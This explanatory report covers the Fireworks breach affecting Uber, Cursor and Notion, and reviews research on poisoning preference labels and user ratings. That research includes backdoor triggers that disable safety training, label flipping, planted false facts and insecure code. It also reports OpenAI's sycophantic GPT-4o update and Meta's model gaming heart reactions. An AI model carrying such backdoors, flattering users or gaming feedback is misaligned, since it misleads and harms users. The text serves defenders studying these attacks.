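On 23 October, attackers breached a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day the intruder used that provider to get into Fireworks' development machines. On 9 November, Fireworks said the intruder had reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and unfinished model weights. It hasn't explained how anyone first got its internal credentials.

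Fireworks blames a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a sometimes lucrative practice called LLMjacking. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that the attribution to this group is Fireworks' own claim. David adds that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

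### What Uber, Cursor and Notion lost

The cloud storage area Uber had built for its vendor contained images of driving licences and the text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Notices in three US states list about 7,870 people, but Uber hasn't given a total. Uber said the stolen credentials didn't give access to its other systems and that it had found no misuse of the data by 10 November.

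The intruder got into Uber's storage area on 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection. An immediate warning might have prevented the theft, although Fireworks may not yet have known which customers were at risk.

A former Uber driver sued Fireworks on 17 November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). In the complaint, the driver estimates that the breach affected thousands or even hundreds of thousands of people.

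Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding records. Such records typically show what a user asked an AI agent to do and the steps it took. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that most of the records dated from 2025 and that users' privacy settings allowed the company to train on them. The intruder obtained the key and copied records from the store. A few contained unmasked credentials, some of which evidently worked on software that Cursor used.

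From there, the intruder reached archived source code, customer support emails and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team. On 29 October, the intruder used another stolen credential to put malicious copies of an Anthropic coding extension in Cursor's extension store. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. Cursor says the exposed records belonged to fewer than 0.05% of users outside its Privacy Mode, and that fewer than 0.01% of customers had keys exposed.

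Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had used Fireworks to run open models in its product and to sort chats with its AI assistant, so that customers could see how their staff used the assistant. The intruder got transcripts of some of those chats, from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label identifying the user or workspace (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). But as with Meta's chats, a name or an unusual detail in the text could still identify someone.

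KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data. While investigating, Notion discovered that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks says its main services keep no data by default and weren't affected, but its November update doesn't address Notion's account. Both statements could be true if Notion used other services or settings. The breach also affected data that some customers had volunteered for Notion's training experiments.

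On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about a small exposed dataset, which Notion believed contained only synthetic test data. Notion cut the connection the next day and had its data at Fireworks deleted. Fireworks didn't confirm until 8 November that customer data had been exposed. Notion later reported that keys to other companies' services had also been exposed, according to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026).

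### Limiting what a credential can open

The usual starting point is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs for its task. Cursor partly followed this rule, since Fireworks' key allowed it to read the coding records but not change them. But read-only access offers little protection if the files contain other credentials. Cursor could have removed old records that Fireworks no longer needed and searched the rest for keys before sharing them.

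Searching for keys helps, but it has to be very thorough because an intruder may need only one. If a store contains 10,000 keys and a scanner finds 99.9% of them, ten remain. Like the filters for personal data, scanners can miss anything without a fixed format, such as a password typed into an ordinary sentence. Annotators who review coding sessions could also see the keys that scanners miss. Developers can reduce the danger by cancelling every key they find in training data as well as masking it, since it may already have been copied elsewhere.

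Credentials can also expire automatically. Suppose an annotation vendor sets up 5,000 accounts for a two-week project and forgets to close 1% of them when it ends. Fifty people would still have access. If every account expired after two weeks unless a manager renewed it, the vendor wouldn't have to remember to close them.

Keys used by software can expire much sooner, sometimes within an hour, so a thief who copies one has little time to use it. This doesn't help much if the thief controls the computer that requests new keys, because the thief can keep getting them. Cursor doesn't say how long the key it gave Fireworks had been valid.

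Network limits make a credential work only from approved places, such as a vendor's servers. Since the attack, Cursor has expanded these limits across its service providers where possible. They would stop someone from using a copied key elsewhere, but not from inside the vendor's network. They are also hard to apply to annotators who work from home, unless the annotators all connect through a remote desktop run by the vendor.

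Anomaly alerts are meant to catch misuse that other controls miss. Uber had switched on alerts for its storage area, but none went off. According to the driver's complaint, Uber explained that Fireworks had validated the credentials and that the data moved along routes Fireworks permitted. An alert for failed logins, unknown accounts or unapproved destinations would therefore not have gone off.

A better alert would also compare requests with the account's normal activity. If a vendor's program usually reads 500 licences an hour, shortly after drivers upload them, a request for thousands of old licences should stand out even when the login is valid. But if the alert goes off at 1,500 an hour, a thief who adds 400 to the usual 500 could copy 7,870 licences in about 20 hours without triggering it. A lower limit would catch that thief sooner but also go off whenever many drivers signed up at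 once.

Uber could also have planted a few fake licences that no legitimate job would open. A thief copying the whole store would open them and trigger an alert, even if they copied it slowly. This works only if the vendor's software requests particular files rather than scanning everything.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks has since replaced affected credentials, removed excessive privileges, tightened network access and improved its logs. These changes address the right weaknesses, but outsiders can't yet tell how well they work.

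### Why contractors may need unreleased models

Developers often have to collect human feedback on a model before releasing it, because labels on an older model's answers are a poor guide to the new model's mistakes. But annotators can often judge answers without access to the model itself. If the developer generates the answers in advance and sends only the text, someone who steals an annotator's account can read that batch of answers but can't use the account to query the model.

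That doesn't work for long conversations, where each answer depends on what the annotator types. Red-teamers also need a live model, since they change their approach after each refusal. The contractor in the Mythos case reportedly worked for a firm that evaluates models, which can easily require live access.

Some testers need a model with fewer safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack on a computer system, the tester may not know whether it can't write one or has only been trained to refuse. This matters because someone might later find a way around the refusal. Developers can find out by testing a version that refuses less or by turning off the separate filters that block dangerous requests. A model with these safeguards reduced could be much more useful to a criminal than the one the developer releases. The press reports on Mythos don't specify which safeguards were active when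 the Discord group used it.

A developer can reduce the risk by running the model on its own systems and giving each tester a personal account that has access to only one model and expires after a few weeks. It can also limit how many requests each account makes. A limit of 300 a day would barely affect someone testing by hand but would make the account nearly worthless to a gang that resells access. Automated tests may need many thousands of requests, so the developer could run those itself, using questions the contractor supplies.

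Anthropic's main public restriction on Mythos Preview was to limit which organisations could use it. The published list doesn't show how many contractors also had access, or whether the firm that evaluated Anthropic's models was among the 40 or so unnamed organisations. After a breach at another supplier, Mixpanel, OpenAI stopped using that company and said it was raising security requirements for all its vendors. The statement doesn't explain how OpenAI limits contractors' use of unreleased models.

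## Experiments with poisoned preference labels

An annotator can try to change a model's behaviour through feedback alone. Since 2023, researchers have tested how much deliberately false feedback this would take. They usually falsify some of the labels in a public preference dataset, train a fairly small model on it and measure how the model's answers change.

These attacks are all simulations, and no case of deliberate sabotage by an annotator appears to be publicly documented. The spammers on Google's chatbot project wanted to be paid for little work and showed no sign of caring what Bard learned. But the absence of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a few hundred dishonest labels could easily pass for honest disagreement, and a developer that discovered them would have little reason to disclose them.

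### What the attacker can change

The number of false labels an attacker needs depends heavily on what the job allows them to do. The most limited attacker sees a prompt and two answers, and can only record the wrong preference, which is known as flipping the label. They can't add any text to the training data. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, regard this as arguably the most realistic case.

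An annotator who also writes prompts can plant a backdoor. The attacker puts a trigger, a rare word or phrase, into some prompts and labels the worse answer to those prompts as better. If the attack works, the finished model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

An attacker who writes answers has the most power, because the answers can contain things the model would never have produced. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset for developers to download has the same power. Well-paid expert projects, such as Katya's at Mercor, often give annotators this power along with the others.

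### What a reward model learns from false labels

A reward model learns from each comparison by reducing a number called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r(chosen) is the reward model's score for the answer the annotator preferred, and r(rejected) is its score for the other answer. The sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), turns the difference between the scores, d = r(chosen) − r(rejected), into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss uses the natural logarithm. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss is calculated the same way whether or not the annotator labeled the pair honestly.

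Suppose honest annotators all agree about which answers on a certain topic are better, and an attacker flips a share f of the labels on that topic. If g is the score gap in favour of the better answer, the average loss is:

average loss = −(1 − f) log σ(g) − f log σ(−g)

This is lowest when σ(g) = 1 − f, which gives the same score gap as in the earlier example of careless work, with 1 − f as the preference rate:

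g = ln((1 − f) / f)

With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model scores the better answer 2.20 higher than the worse one. With 30% flipped, the gap shrinks to 0.85. With 60% flipped, it is −0.41, meaning the worse answer scores higher.

An attacker can flip 60% of the labels on a small topic while changing very little of the dataset. If the topic makes up 1% of 100,000 comparisons, this takes 600 flips, or 0.6% of the data. The change would hardly show up in ordinary tests. If the reward model is right on 75% of other comparisons but only 25% on this topic, its overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

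In practice, the attack is harder because a reward model doesn't learn each topic separately. It learns from the other 99,000 comparisons that accurate, clear answers should score higher, and it applies this to the attacker's topic too. If it couldn't distinguish that topic from the rest at all, the effect would be the same as flipping 0.6% of the labels on every topic, and the gap would be 5.11 in favour of the better answer. Real reward models fall between these extremes. They can probably learn a bias about a named company more easily than one about a vague category such as contract questions, because the name makes the affected comparisons easy to recognise.

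An attacker needs fewer labels to reverse the result when honest annotators disagree with each other. If honest annotators always choose the better answer and the attacker always chooses the worse one, the attacker needs just over half of the topic's labels. If honest annotators choose the better answer only 80% of the time, the attacker needs just over 37.5%.

A trigger word that nobody else uses helps the attacker even more. The attacker supplies every label on prompts that contain it, so all the labels on this tiny "topic" are false. Under the formula, the gap between the scores then has no limit, and training keeps widening it in the wrong direction.

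### Planting a trigger

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether an annotator could plant a trigger that switches off a model's safety training. They used about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which annotators had chosen the less harmful of two answers. The researchers added a trigger word to some prompts, swapped the labels for those prompts, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the data. An annotator on the original project could have made both changes, because the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers.

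Poisoned labels easily corrupted the reward model. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or about 212 comparisons, this fell to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger. Accuracy stayed at 74.5% for prompts without it, so a developer running standard tests would have seen nothing wrong.

The main model was much harder to corrupt. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,100. They concluded that RLHF was "surprisingly robust" to this attack and that poisoning 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggested that RLHF tolerates false labels partly because it already has to handle honest disagreement. The attacker also can't choose or label the answers the main model writes during reinforcement learning.

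Once established, the backdoor also worked on harmful subjects that were absent from the poisoned prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same poisoned data didn't have this effect. RLHF is useful for safety training because it generalizes beyond the training prompts, but this also extended the backdoor to new subjects.

The 5% threshold depends on the set-up. Poisoning 3% was enough when the researchers ran the reinforcement learning stage twice, or when they poisoned only prompts about murder. In the second case, the backdoor worked mostly on prompts about murder. The set-up also favoured the attacker because nobody checked the labels and both training stages used the same prompts.

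Whether poisoning 5% of the labels is impractical also depends on the size of the project. At one comparison a minute, an annotator could produce 2,100 false labels in 35 hours. Poisoning 5% of a million comparisons would take more than 800 hours at that rate, which would probably require several people or one person with many accounts.

### Changing only the labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLHFPoison* that annotators can often only rank answers, and that an odd trigger word is easy to spot. They therefore changed only the labels. They aimed to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model write longer answers, which cost more when customers pay by length, without making it noticeably less safe.

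The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset. When they chose the flips at random from comparisons in which the shorter answer had won, the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the unpoisoned model to 57.1% of prompts. When software chose the flips after analysing the whole dataset, this rose to 73.1%. The average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 74 with the random flips and 86 with the software's. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7% with the random flips, but only to 9.9% with the software's.

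An ordinary annotator sees only a small part of a dataset, so the random flips better indicate what one person could achieve alone. In another test, the share of answers with exclamation marks rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. But length and punctuation are both very easy for a reward model to measure, and it would probably take more flips to teach a model a false medical claim or a habit of writing insecure code.

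### Promoting a brand

In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues let the attacker write answers. They poisoned two public datasets by adding comparisons in which the preferred answer mentioned a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six names, two attitudes and two datasets. The added comparisons equalled 1% of the larger dataset and 4.6% of the smaller one.

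The researchers used a simpler form of reinforcement learning than OpenAI did for InstructGPT. An 11-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, a poisoned reward model chose the best, and they trained the main model on those choices. They did this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions became more common each round and ended up in at least 10% of answers.

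By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks worked. In ten of the 12 favourable attacks, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers to test prompts. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five of those attacks they appeared in 3% or less of the answers.

These results are good evidence that repeated training can amplify a small bias, but the most successful attacks would fail in practice because users would quickly complain about a chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in nearly every answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might want mentions only where they fit the question, but leave that harder task for later work.

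### Training without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the preference labels, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). This removes one of the two stages that Rando and Tramèr thought might protect RLHF. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, repeated the trigger attack on three 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, using the same Anthropic data.

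Random poisoning still required corrupting 4 to 5% of the comparisons, much as with RLHF. But poisoning 0.5% had a similar effect when the researchers chose which comparisons to poison by first studying a clean version of the same model. GPT-4 rated how harmful the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers were on a scale of 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average rating was 3.42 with 0.5% of the data chosen this way and poisoned, and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random.

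The number of passes makes a large difference. After only two, the carefully chosen 0.5% scored 2.09, barely more than the 1.99 for a random 0.5%. The attacker also needs a close copy of the target model, because the best comparisons to poison differ between models. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, although the latter two shared 22% of theirs. An outside annotator wouldn't normally have such a copy unless the developer was training a model that anyone could download.

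Without a trigger, the attack needed far more false labels. An attacker had to flip about 25% of the data when selecting examples carefully, and about 50% when selecting them at random. This fits the idealised formula, because an attacker who wants a model to be harmful on every subject can't focus on one small topic and has to outvote honest annotators across the whole dataset.

### How few flips could be enough

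Two later papers study label flipping mathematically. Kusaka and colleagues note that a reward model summarises each answer with a limited number of features, such as 4,096 for one version of Llama 2. If a dataset has many more comparisons than features, different sets of flips can push the reward model in the same direction, and an attacker can choose the smallest set.

They applied this to the attack that lengthens answers, which had flipped 5% of the labels. They cut the number of flips needed by 20 to 30% in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons and by 8 to 13% in one of 73,907. They found no reduction in a dataset of 3,820, which was small compared with the number of features. In the best case, an attacker might therefore need to flip about 3.5% of the labels instead of 5%.

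That best case overstates the saving, because the attack also became weaker. The original flips made the model's answers 55% longer, but the reduced set made them only 27% longer. The method also assumes that the attacker can see every label in the dataset. The theory is still useful to developers because it suggests that collecting more comparisons protects a model less than one might expect, and that a reward model with more features can be harder to steer.

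Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study DPO on a fixed dataset, using a simple kind of model whose choices depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that flipping a given label always pushes training by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. Because each push has a maximum size, the attacker needs a minimum number of flips:

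number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

G measures how strongly the honest data would pull the model away from the attacker's goal, and β is a training setting that scales the effect of each comparison. If G is 100 and β is 0.1, an attacker must flip at least 500 labels to reach the goal exactly.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with a certain number of flips can succeed. This is a much stronger assurance than finding that known attacks failed. But the proofs don't extend to a large chatbot, and the tests on real preference data were tiny. In one, the researchers planted a solution of seven flips among 50 comparisons, and both of their methods found it.

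### The test of October 2026

In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) mainly study poisoned data that improves a model's test scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. They also tried poisoning preference data. In 10% of the training pairs, the preferred answer was negative about AI and the other gave similar information without the negativity.

After one pass of DPO, they asked the models new questions about AI. Pythia-2.8B gave a negative answer 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 7% of the time, up from 1% for each before training. Yet both models had learned the false preferences almost perfectly. Pythia gave the negative answer a higher probability than its alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and Qwen did in 99.6%.

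This is possible because DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, but the model won't necessarily write the higher-ranked answer. Suppose training makes a model ten times as likely to write a hostile paragraph as a neutral one. If the model is a thousand times as likely to write a third paragraph as either of those, it will almost never write the hostile one.

When Wu and colleagues instead trained models to imitate poisoned answers, 82 to 100% of the attacks on new prompts succeeded with 2 to 10% of the data poisoned. Those tests used different models and mostly different tasks, and the researchers ran each set-up only once. Still, the difference is large enough that a developer with limited time should probably check the sample answers its contractors write before their preference labels.

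The 7% and 30% rates seem to conflict with the earlier finding that randomly poisoning 4 to 5% of the data was enough for DPO, but the experiments differed. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a fixed trigger and up to five passes through the data, while Wu and colleagues used a broad topic and one pass. A topic is harder to learn as a trigger because it can be expressed in many different words.

| Study | What the attacker could change | Models | Share poisoned | Result |
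|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 5% | A trigger switched off safety training |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | LLaMA-7B | 5% | Longer answers to 73.1% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Answers and labels | FLAN-T5, 11B | 1–4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks worked |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels | Three 7B models | 0.5% chosen, 4–5% random | A trigger produced harmful answers |
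| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels | Mistral 7B | 25% chosen, 50% random | Harmful answers without a trigger |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Labels | Phi-3.5-mini; Llama 2, 7B and 13B | About 3.5–4.6% | Longer answers, with fewer flips |
| Yang and colleagues | Labels | Simple model with fixed features | 7 of 50 comparisons | Found the planted solution |
| Wu and colleagues | Answers and labels | Pythia-2.8B; Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 30% and 7% success on new prompts |

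None of these models has more than 13 billion parameters, and all are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Rando and Tramèr found that the 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to poison than the smaller one, but that range is too narrow to predict the result for a much larger model.

### Voting and limits on each worker

Majority voting, a common quality check, can also limit sabotage if the vendor assigns annotators at random. Suppose three annotators judge each comparison and an attacker controls a fraction *a* of the accounts. The attacker alone decides the outcome when they hold at least two of the three votes, which has probability 3*a*² − 2*a*³. An attacker with 5% of the accounts decides 0.7% of items, and one with 20% decides 10.4%.

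Voting protects close comparisons much less. If honest annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time, they will sometimes split, and one dishonest vote can then decide the label. With a single annotator per item, an attacker who holds 5% of the accounts and always votes for the worse answer raises the share of wrong labels from 20% to 24%. With three annotators, the share rises from 10.4% to 14.5%. Using three annotators makes the labels more accurate overall, but the attacker adds about four percentage points of error in both cases.

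Voting also depends on random assignment. When annotators compete for tasks, as Fowler described, an attacker could open several accounts and try to claim the same items with each. Small groups of specialists are vulnerable too. If a project has only 50 cardiologists, ten accounts make up 20% of them.

Three votes per comparison cost three times as much as one, but a developer could pay for the extra votes only on sensitive topics. In the example where 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons cover one topic, two extra votes on each of those 1,000 would increase the total number of labels by just 2%.

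A developer can also limit how many labels any one worker contributes. The poisoning experiments don't measure how well such limits work, because they treat false labels as a share of the data regardless of who supplied them, but simple arithmetic suggests that limits would help. If nobody may label more than 50 of the 1,000 comparisons on a topic, an attacker needs 12 accounts to flip 600 of them. A single annotator who flipped all 50 would reduce the idealised score gap only to 2.94. The limit has to apply to each topic as well as to the whole project, and it fails if one person can rent a dozen accounts.

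Rando and Tramèr suggest defending against triggers by having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. If an attacker holds 5% of the accounts and the vendor assigns the ranking at random, honest annotators will rank the answers to about 95% of the attacker's prompts. The reward model then mostly learns that the safer answer is better even when the trigger is present. This adds little cost to general projects but is harder on expert projects, where the person who wrote a question about an unusual tax rule may be the only one available who can judge the answers.

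### Training methods that expect errors

Developers can also change the loss so that false labels do less harm. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, describe a version of DPO that assumes a share ε of labels is wrong. The same correction for a reward model would be:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2ε)

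If mistakes are random and the assumed error rate ε is right, the errors cancel out on average. The correction is much less effective against someone who concentrates false labels on one topic. Suppose the developer assumes 10% of all labels are wrong. On a topic where the attacker flips 30%, the correction improves the idealised gap from 0.85 to 1.10. But where the attacker flips 60%, it moves the gap from −0.41 to −0.51, making the reward model slightly more confident in the wrong answer.

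Afzali and colleagues propose another method, mainly to save money on annotation. They train a small model on some human labels and use it to label the remaining comparisons. Each of these gets a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the small model's confidence:

weight = 2 × (σ(d) − 0.5)

Here d is the difference between the small model's scores for the two answers. If the small model learned the idealised gaps above, a topic with 10% of its labels flipped would get a weight of 0.8, one with 30% flipped would get 0.4, and one with 60% flipped would get only 0.2. At 60%, the preference would still be reversed, so weighting would reduce the effect of a successful attack without correcting it.

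The method could be more useful for reducing the number of outside labels a developer needs. A separate reward model judged the answers and rated the model trained with this method, using human labels on 20% of the data, above one trained with ordinary DPO using human labels on all of it. In the Anthropic dataset the researchers used, 20% is about 34,000 comparisons. A developer could give that work to a small, carefully vetted group. But an attacker inside the group would have more influence than before, because the small model would copy the attacker's bias into its own labels.

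### Filtering and separating the data

Removing suspicious examples after collection has mostly failed. Wang and colleagues dropped the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss, on the theory that false labels are hard to fit. The poisoned model still wrote longer answers to 65.3% of prompts, down from 73.1%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12%. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried filters based on loss, the model's internal representation of each example, and how each example would change the model, but none reliably separated the poisoned comparisons from the clean ones.

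Poisoned data can look unusually clean because an attacker with a trigger labels consistently, while honest annotators contradict one another. A model may therefore learn the false labels more easily than the true ones. Wu and colleagues found in fine-tuning tests that poisoned examples had lower losses than clean ones after training, and they suggest that filtering out the examples with the lowest losses might work better. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried this, it caught about 60% of the carefully chosen poisoned comparisons but worked poorly on those chosen at random.

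Using separate datasets for the main model and the reward model looks more promising. Baumgärtner and colleagues used the same poisoned source to fine-tune the main model and to train the reward model. When they let a clean reward model choose among the poisoned model's answers, it selected few that mentioned the target unless most of the available answers did. They recommend using different sources for the two stages, or at least a trusted source for the reward model. They only simulated the clean reward model's choices and didn't retrain the main model on them, so the protection could be weaker or stronger over several rounds.

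A developer could do this by buying sample answers from one vendor and preference labels from another, provided the two don't use the same annotators. This wouldn't stop an attacker who only flips labels to encourage something the main model already does fairly often, such as giving long answers, because the model produces enough of those for a corrupted reward model to reward. DPO also has no separate reward model to keep clean, but the developer can still separate the fine-tuning data from the preference data.

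Finally, a developer can have its own staff label a small test set for each sensitive topic. If a reward model prefers the worse answer on most comparisons about one company, 20 trusted comparisons about that company would probably reveal it. They wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless one of the prompts contained the trigger.

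## Attacks through users' ratings of answers

Training can use judgements from users as well as annotators. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers that anyone with an account can use, and a developer can train on those ratings without hiring a contractor.

### From a button to a reward

A rating covers a single answer, whereas a preference label compares two. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on the heart emojis, or "Love" reactions, that people can leave on Meta AI's answers. Meta built a reward model from a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. During reinforcement learning, this model scored new answers alongside two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety.

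People leave hearts on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained hardest for hearts got 28% more of them than one trained without them, or roughly 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often leave a heart when they end a chat, so the model learned to say goodbye too much. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

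Some products learn from what people do, without asking for a rating. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

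0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor can release a new version and collect the data for the next one within two hours. According to the same post, most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a model every few months.

### What users notice and models miss

Ratings are cheap and plentiful, and they come from the people the product is for. They can also contain information that a developer can't get by asking another AI model. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how well two models improved flawed answers with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. In real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from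 26% to 53%.

A thumbs-down contains less information than a comment. The closest equivalent in the study was a message that said only that the answer was wrong. When the researchers tried it on answers with planted errors, it raised Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and Qwen's from 49.2% to 59.5%.

The researchers then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better answer in real conversations where only the answer written with the user's comment had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of Gemini Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. These figures are approximate because another AI model decided which problems were fixed, and its decisions agreed poorly with a human checker's on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). On planted errors, where agreement was much better (0.81), Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed to choose the corrected answer in 45% of Gemini Flash's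 cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only asked models to revise answers and didn't train any on the feedback. Still, a developer that uses an AI judge to filter out mistaken ratings could easily discard some of the most useful ones.

Many honest comments are also poor material for general training. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan is stating a personal preference. A model classified only 47.9% of the comments as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

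### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

User ratings can make a model behave worse even when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

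OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much each change contributed, so the ratings were probably one cause among several.

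OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but their approval was a weak check because the model had learned to please users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the technical term for this sort of flattery, and it decided to rely on the evaluations and user test.

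OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that please people at first and disappoint them later, but it may not help when people go on enjoying the flattery.

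### What one malicious user could do

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single ordinary user could plant false information in a model. The team, mostly at MIT, assumed an attacker who can type prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers or edit the training data. The attacker has to get the model to produce the false information some of the time and approve it when it appears.

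They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on Qwen2.5-7B. The main training method was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because it needs only a good or bad label for each answer. It trains the main model directly, making approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. The standard dataset had 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned.

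The first test used an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model answered 5% of two-option questions by choosing the false claim that wags exist. After training, it did so for 51%, or 65% with a stronger version of the attack. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version did more to remove the model's preference for the true answer than to create one for the false claim.

Invented financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, had a larger effect. The model chose the false headline 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. The rate was still 73% when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. They concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, perhaps because the poisoned ratings all push the same way and most ordinary ratings concern other things.

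But people usually ask a chatbot open questions, and the model's answers to those mostly did not contain the false facts. It reverted to facts it had learned earlier, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time.

Insecure code was the most worrying result. The researchers trained the model to write programs that don't check a website's identity, which can let someone intercept data. With only the standard 200 poisoned examples, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of answers to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same in all these experiments.

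The attack was much weaker with direct preference optimisation. The paper describes the effects as comparable, but it reports rates of only 11% for multiple-choice questions about the invented animal and 5% for open ones.

### How close this comes to a real product

This route of attack is realistic, since OpenAI has trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and even GPT-5 produced the requested false text in 43% of the researchers' attempts. However, the researchers didn't train GPT-5. The models they trained were small, all the ratings came from software, and they couldn't test the safeguards that commercial developers use.

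The attacker's share of the data was also very high. Meta's reward model learned from 100,000 answers with hearts, so 200 malicious hearts would have been 0.2% of them. If Meta had picked those 100,000 at random from ten million, it would have used only about two of the attacker's 200. The finding that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share applies only to examples the developer selects for training.

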